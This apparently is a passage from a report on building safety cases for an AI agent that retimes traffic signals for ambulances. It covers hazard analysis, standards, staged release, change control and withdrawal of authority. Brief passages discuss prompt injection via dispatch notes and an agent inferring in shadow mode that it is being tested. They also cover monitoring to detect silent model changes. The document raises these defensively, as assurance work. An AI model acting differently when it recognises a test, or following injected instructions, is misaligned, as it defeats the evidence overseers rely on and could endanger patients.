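A more serious weakness is that the agencies recommend giving agents more autonomy as evidence accumulates but don't specify how much evidence is enough. Suppose an agent has made 3,000 proposals under supervision and none was unsafe. By the zero-failure calculation, its operator can be 95% confident that fewer than one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, as long as future conditions resemble past ones. But she still can't tell from any of these texts whether she may stop approving each proposal.

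## Safety cases: combining the evidence before deployment

An operator who wants to let an agent act without approving each proposal has to weigh test results, experiments and operating records together to make one decision. Engineers in older industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators have long asked for one from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

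A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Suppose a city claims that its traffic signals never show green to two crossing streams of traffic at the same time. Its evidence is a test certificate for the conflict monitor in each signal cabinet. The argument is that the monitor checks the lamps directly, so it works whatever commands the signals receive. If someone can change the monitor's settings over the network, the argument fails even though the certificate is genuine.

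### A claim about an ambulance agent

Suppose the city wants the ambulance agent from the earlier examples to retime signals at 40 junctions. Each junction keeps its conflict monitor and its fixed-logic preemption, which vehicles trigger by transmitter. The city's main claim could be:

*Within its operating envelope, version 1 of the agent can set signal timings alone in this district without causing more deaths and injuries than fixed preemption alone.*

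The claim specifies a version, district, authority level and comparison, because evidence about one version or district may not apply to another.

The agent would replace signal preemption, which already seems to work, so the comparison sets a high standard. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Preemption for Emergency Vehicles* (2006), preemption cut emergency-vehicle crashes at junctions in Plano, Texas, from 2.3 a year to less than one every five years. In Denver, it saved about 70 seconds per response on a route with three to six signals. Other changes may have contributed to both results.

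If the city had Plano's later rate of 0.2 crashes a year, it would need 15 crash-free years (3 / 0.2) to show with 95% confidence that the agent was no worse. The city therefore has to measure more frequent events that can lead to harm, such as an ambulance braking for a red light.

### Finding the hazards with STPA

A safety case can only cover hazards that its writers have found. Analysts using STPA, the method that the joint advice on agents recommends, look for hazards in the commands that people and software give, as well as in broken parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes rental cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries in Washington state, the device disabled them all, even though no part had failed, and the ferries stood still until tow trucks arrived.

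STPA has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them. For the ambulance agent, the losses are injuries in traffic and harm to patients who get help too late. The hazards include crossing green lights, an emergency vehicle held at a junction, and a queue across a fire station's exit.
2. They draw who controls what. Dispatchers give the agent its tasks, the agent commands the signal controllers, and detectors and vehicle trackers report back. A traffic operator can stop the agent.
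3. They ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. They look for reasons why someone or something would give that unsafe command.

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the agent's two main commands, they give this list:

| | Give an ambulance a green light | Return to normal timing |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A second ambulance on the cross street gets no green | A junction stays on priority after the ambulance has turned off |
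| Given when it creates a hazard | A false request gets a green, or the green leads to a closed road | Signals return to normal with another ambulance close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | One junction turns green before the next, so cars fill the road ahead of the ambulance | Junctions recover in an order that sends one queue into another |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The green ends before the ambulance crosses, or lasts until the cross street backs up | Extra green for the cross street lasts until the main road backs up |

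For the fourth step, *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists possible causes such as a wrong model of the process, missing or late feedback, conflicting controllers and changes over time. These suggest why the second ambulance might get no green light. It could belong to a neighbouring county and be missing from the agent's data, or its position could arrive 30 seconds late. A second agent might control the next district. A crew might say "we're clear" to mean they are free for another call, and the agent might take it to mean that the vehicle has passed the junction.

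Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that engineers can also apply STPA to systems already in use, which would help call centres that adopted agents without such an analysis.

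STPA doesn't estimate how often a scenario occurs. Leveson and Thomas object to giving software a failure probability because its failures aren't random. Butler and Finelli assigned software a failure rate because its inputs arrive more or less at random. A city can combine the two approaches by using STPA to identify the situations to test, then using the number of tests without a failure to estimate an upper bound on the agent's failure rate in each situation.

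### What the conflict monitor can't prevent

The monitor covers only one of the hazards above, crossing greens. The others can occur while every lamp shows a legal combination.

A second ambulance can be blocked under ordinary preemption too. HMP Global Learning Network's *Emergency Vehicle Driving and Traffic Preemption* explains that when two emergency vehicles arrive together, only one gets priority. It gives the transmitter's range as 1,800 feet (about 550 metres). An ambulance travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in about 40 seconds, so a second one might wait about as long.

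An agent that plans a whole route could make this much worse. With eight signals 400 metres apart, the last is 2,800 metres, or about 200 seconds, from the first. If the agent turned all eight green at the start, an ambulance on the last cross street could wait more than three minutes.

Ranking the requests removes most of this extra wait. Texas already ranks them, and a request from a railway crossing always overrides one from an emergency vehicle, according to TxDOT's *Preemption by Emergency Vehicles*. The city could rank the agent's requests below those sent directly by vehicles. The second ambulance's transmitter would then cancel a green light that the agent was holding for a vehicle still two kilometres away. If both ambulances were close, the second would wait about as long as it does now.

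False priority requests also produce legal green lights. Someone might copy a vehicle's signal or put a prompt injection in a dispatch note. A safety gate could check each request against the ambulance's tracker. If the gate refused one genuine request in 100, a district with 40 ambulance runs a day would have one such refusal every two or three days. The harm would usually be small, because the vehicle could still request a green light directly.

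Gridlock can build up from actions that are each harmless. Suppose a single-lane cross street carries 600 cars an hour and the agent holds it at red for 90 seconds. Fifteen cars arrive and, at seven metres each, form a 105-metre queue. If the previous junction is 100 metres back, the queue blocks it. A 90-second limit may therefore work on some streets but not others.

Even on a longer street, five such holds an hour take away 450 of 3,600 seconds, or 12.5% of the street's capacity. If traffic normally uses 90% of that capacity, the queue grows for as long as the holds continue. Long waits may also lead drivers to lose respect for the red signal and go through it, according to *Employ Emergency Vehicle Preemption*, and the monitor can't stop them.

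### Claims, evidence and remaining doubt

The main claim depends on at least five smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Fallback | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing streams never get green together | Monitor tests in all 40 cabinets, and proof that the agent can't reach the settings | Flashing signals at that junction | A technician may have entered the wrong permitted combinations |
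| No emergency vehicle waits over 20 seconds longer than under fixed preemption | Thousands of simulated encounters between two to five vehicles, then live measurements | Direct requests override the agent | Vehicles from other counties may lack a compatible transmitter |
| Only genuine vehicles get priority | Attacks by an outside team, and a tracker that reports by a separate route | Refuse the agent's request, leave direct requests working | Someone may falsify both sources |
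| Queues never block a fire station, hospital or railway crossing | Simulation with measured traffic, and detectors at each exit | Cancel all holds and clear the exit first | An unusual event may fill the roads before the agent acts |
| Fixed preemption takes over when the agent fails or leaves its envelope | Tests that freeze the agent, cut its network and feed it old data | Controllers ignore commands that are too old | The agent may keep running normally while its picture of the city is wrong |

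Some measures can serve as evidence for several claims. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often the agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation when it should, and whether people can interrupt it. The city would have to define "unsafe action" for its own streets, and the STPA table provides a starting list.

The second and fifth claims are credible only because fixed preemption stays in place. If the city removed the transmitters to save money, every ambulance would depend on the agent, and the evidence would have to be far stronger. A sensible safety case would therefore allow the agent only as a supplement to fixed preemption.

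### What the standards offer

The main international document on AI in protective systems is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it offers information without imposing requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety techniques are enough for engineers to develop and review class I technology, but they work only in part for class II and don't work for class III. A large language model almost certainly belongs in class III.

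TR 5469 also distinguishes six usage levels, from A1, where AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system, to D, where AI is separate enough to have no effect on any safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) gives an example of level D. The AI predicts how leaked hydrogen will spread and shows operators the result, while an independent emergency shutdown system uses conventional logic.

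The ambulance agent could also be at level D in relation to the conflict monitor. But no conventional safety function protects a patient whose ambulance is stuck in a queue, so a vendor's claim that the agent is "level D" would give a city little assurance about patient safety.

ISO/IEC lists three ways to reduce risk, in order of preference: inherently safe design, protective devices and information for users. Their technical report TR 5469 provides methods only for protective devices. For the ambulance agent, inherently safe design could mean never connecting it to the junction beside a railway crossing, which would avoid much of the testing.

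TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will add requirements. Its first part is for use with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. TR 5469 was still listed as current in August, so a city writing its safety case in 2026 could not rely on the successor.

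UL 4600, a US standard written mainly for driverless vehicles, makes the safety case central. It lists topics that authors must cover or explain why they left out. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show after release whether the claims still hold. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI in road vehicles, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes its process as starting with the safety argument, before anyone collects data or trains a model. This order makes it harder for developers to fit the argument to whatever tests they happened to run.

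Researchers at the University of York published two more detailed methods. AMLAS (2021) covers a machine-learned component in six stages, from defining its safety role to deployment, and requires evidence about the training data. A city that buys an agent built on a commercial language model can't supply that evidence, and the vendor may not be willing to. SACE (2022) covers a whole autonomous system in its surroundings, including what it does outside its operating envelope. It fits the ambulance agent better, because most of the case depends on the limits around the agent and on tests of its behaviour.

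None of these documents specifies how many clean runs would justify giving a language-model agent more authority. Al-Refai and colleagues found similar gaps in power, vehicles, computing and communications, including a lack of standard evaluations and too little use of formal proof together with live monitoring. They want a shared scheme with graded certification, as in aviation. That would help small cities, which can't each invent their own criteria.

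No operator appears to have published a safety case for an AI agent that controls infrastructure. The closest examples come from driverless vehicles. Waymo and Aurora, a driverless-truck company, have described how they build their safety cases but have not published complete cases with the full evidence. Publishing them would let outsiders look for mistakes, but it would also help attackers. In Xia's experiment, knowing the gate's design helped attackers. A city could publish its claims and test results but show the details of its gates only to assessors.

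### Staged release

A staged release collects evidence while limiting the harm the agent can do. The figures below are for the invented district with 40 runs a day. They assume that two ambulances need the same junction within a minute of each other about once a week.

| Stage | Enter when | Leave when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data: the agent plans for two years of recorded runs | STPA is complete and the version is frozen | No plan breaks a limit in 29,200 runs, and reviewers accept all 104 two-ambulance plans |
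| Simulation with equipment attached: real signal controllers, simulated traffic | The simulator reproduces queues measured in the city | 3,000 two-ambulance encounters pass, and every injected fault triggers the fallback |
| Shadow mode: live data, no commands carried out | The agent can read live data but can't write to the signals | 3,000 runs contain no unsafe plan |
| Advice: an operator sees each route plan and enters the changes | Operators have practised rejecting bad plans | Engineers have found a cause for every rejected plan |
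| Limited authority: ten junctions, one ambulance at a time, outside rush hour | The fallback has worked in a live drill | 3,000 runs pass without a blocked exit or a wait over the limit |
| Wider authority: the city relaxes one limit at a time | Assessors have reviewed the live results | There is no exit, and monitoring continues |

The 104 recorded encounters can show at best that the agent mishandles fewer than about 3% of encounters (3 / 104). That rate still allows one or two mistakes a year, so the simulation uses 3,000 encounters, enough to support an error rate below one in 1,000 if the simulator is realistic.

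Replay also can't show what queues the agent's timings would have caused, because the recorded cars were reacting to the old signal timings. Shadow mode has the same problem, even though its data is live. Drivers first react to the agent's plans at the advice stage, so the city should wait until then to make any claims about queues.

Shadow mode gives some protection against an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because its inputs are real. But an agent that reads the lamps' status would find that its commands had no effect, and could infer that it was being tested. Engineers can withhold the status during the trial, but they then have to test separately how the agent uses it.

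Shadow mode takes 75 days to reach 3,000 runs at 40 runs a day. Limited authority takes 300 days if the ten junctions together have ten suitable runs a day.

### Changes that require new tests

If a vendor replaced the model every three months, it would interrupt this trial after about 900 runs. That many runs can support only a claim that the failure rate is below one in 300, so the city would never reach the exit criterion. ISO/IEC warns of a similar problem with models that keep learning, because their behaviour moves further from what engineers tested.

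The city therefore needs a contract that freezes the model for a year or more, and a rule for each kind of change:

| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Replay, then each later stage up to the previous authority level |
| Edited prompt | Replay and simulation, then a shorter period in shadow mode |
| New or altered tool | STPA, because the agent may have new commands, then simulation and shadow mode |
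| New data source | STPA, because the source may bring new errors or prompt injection, then simulation and shadow mode |
| New road layout | Simulation of the affected junctions, with the agent's authority there suspended |
| Wider limits | Simulation with those limits, then a trial at a few junctions |

Even a corrected spelling mistake in a prompt should go through replay, which computers can finish overnight.

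The city can shorten the work of assessing a new model by running the old and new versions on the 29,200 stored cases. If they choose different plans in 50 cases, engineers can study those 50 first. Agreement on the rest shows little about situations missing from the records, so the new version still has to pass the simulated emergencies and spend time in shadow mode.

Vendors may also change a hosted model without telling the customer. The city could detect this by running the same 100 cases every night and comparing the results. It would first have to measure how much the results vary when the model has not changed.

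### Withdrawing authority

Ordinary software should return the signals to fixed preemption when any of these events occurs:

- A conflict monitor trips shortly after a command from the agent.
- A sixth ambulance enters the district, a detector fails or an evacuation begins.
- The agent's list of ambulances differs from the trackers' list for more than 30 seconds.
- A queue reaches a protected exit.

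Slower changes need a statistical rule. Suppose the gate refused two of every 1,000 commands in shadow mode, and the agent sends 1,000 a week. The city could withdraw the agent's authority if the gate refuses eight or more in one week, and engineers could then investigate. If the underlying refusal rate had not changed, chance would cause that many refusals in about 0.1% of weeks, or about once in 17 years. To count refusals correctly, the city needs logs that separate the agent's commands from everyone else's. CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI an identity in the logs that no person or other machine shares.

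The software must also withdraw authority safely. If it cancels a green light while an ambulance is entering the junction, the precaution could cause a crash. It should let the current green finish and hand the next junction over to fixed preemption.

The Federal Highway Administration warns that even ordinary signal preemption does not guarantee a green light, for example because pedestrians may still be crossing, and that drivers must be prepared to stop. A crew that has had a green light at every junction for a year may slow down less. Regular drills without the agent would keep crews in the habit of slowing down at junctions and would also test the fallback.

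### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A safety case can also hide danger. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. The Nimrod Review (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the case largely as paperwork, and missed serious dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified.

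Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook and the study of 27 program versions, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that supports them and overlook the rest. She recommended that analysts try to show that it is unsafe instead. The ambulance agent's vendor could easily make this mistake by collecting thousands of quiet night-time runs, which are weak evidence of how the agent would handle two ambulances at rush hour.

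Independent assessors are the usual safeguard, but independence on paper isn't enough. The Nimrod review also criticised QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser. The city should pay the assessors itself, give them the raw logs and let them run their own tests. They also need the power to delay a release, because managers with a deadline may otherwise proceed anyway, as the London Ambulance Service's did in 1992 with 81 problem reports still open.

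A more direct answer to Leveson's objection is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the safety case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study assurance arguments, call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater" and want authors to record and resolve each one. Before testing begins, the city could write down which result would refute each claim. For the second claim, that might be a single ambulance held 21 seconds longer than under fixed preemption. A separate team would then get two weeks and a budget to try to produce that result in the simulator. If the team fails, its attempts support the claim better than another thousand ordinary runs would.

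Authors can also state their confidence in each claim. If the city is 95% confident in each of the five claims, its confidence in the main claim could be as low as 75%, because the five 5% doubts may add up. To be 95% confident in the main claim, it would need 99% confidence in each of the five. A test based on clean runs would then take about 4,600 runs instead of 3,000, since ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

This calculation assumes that the five claims cover every important hazard. The city can check this by counting the hazards found at each stage that STPA missed. If three turn up during ten months of limited authority, the list was incomplete, and the city should repeat the analysis before adding an eleventh junction.
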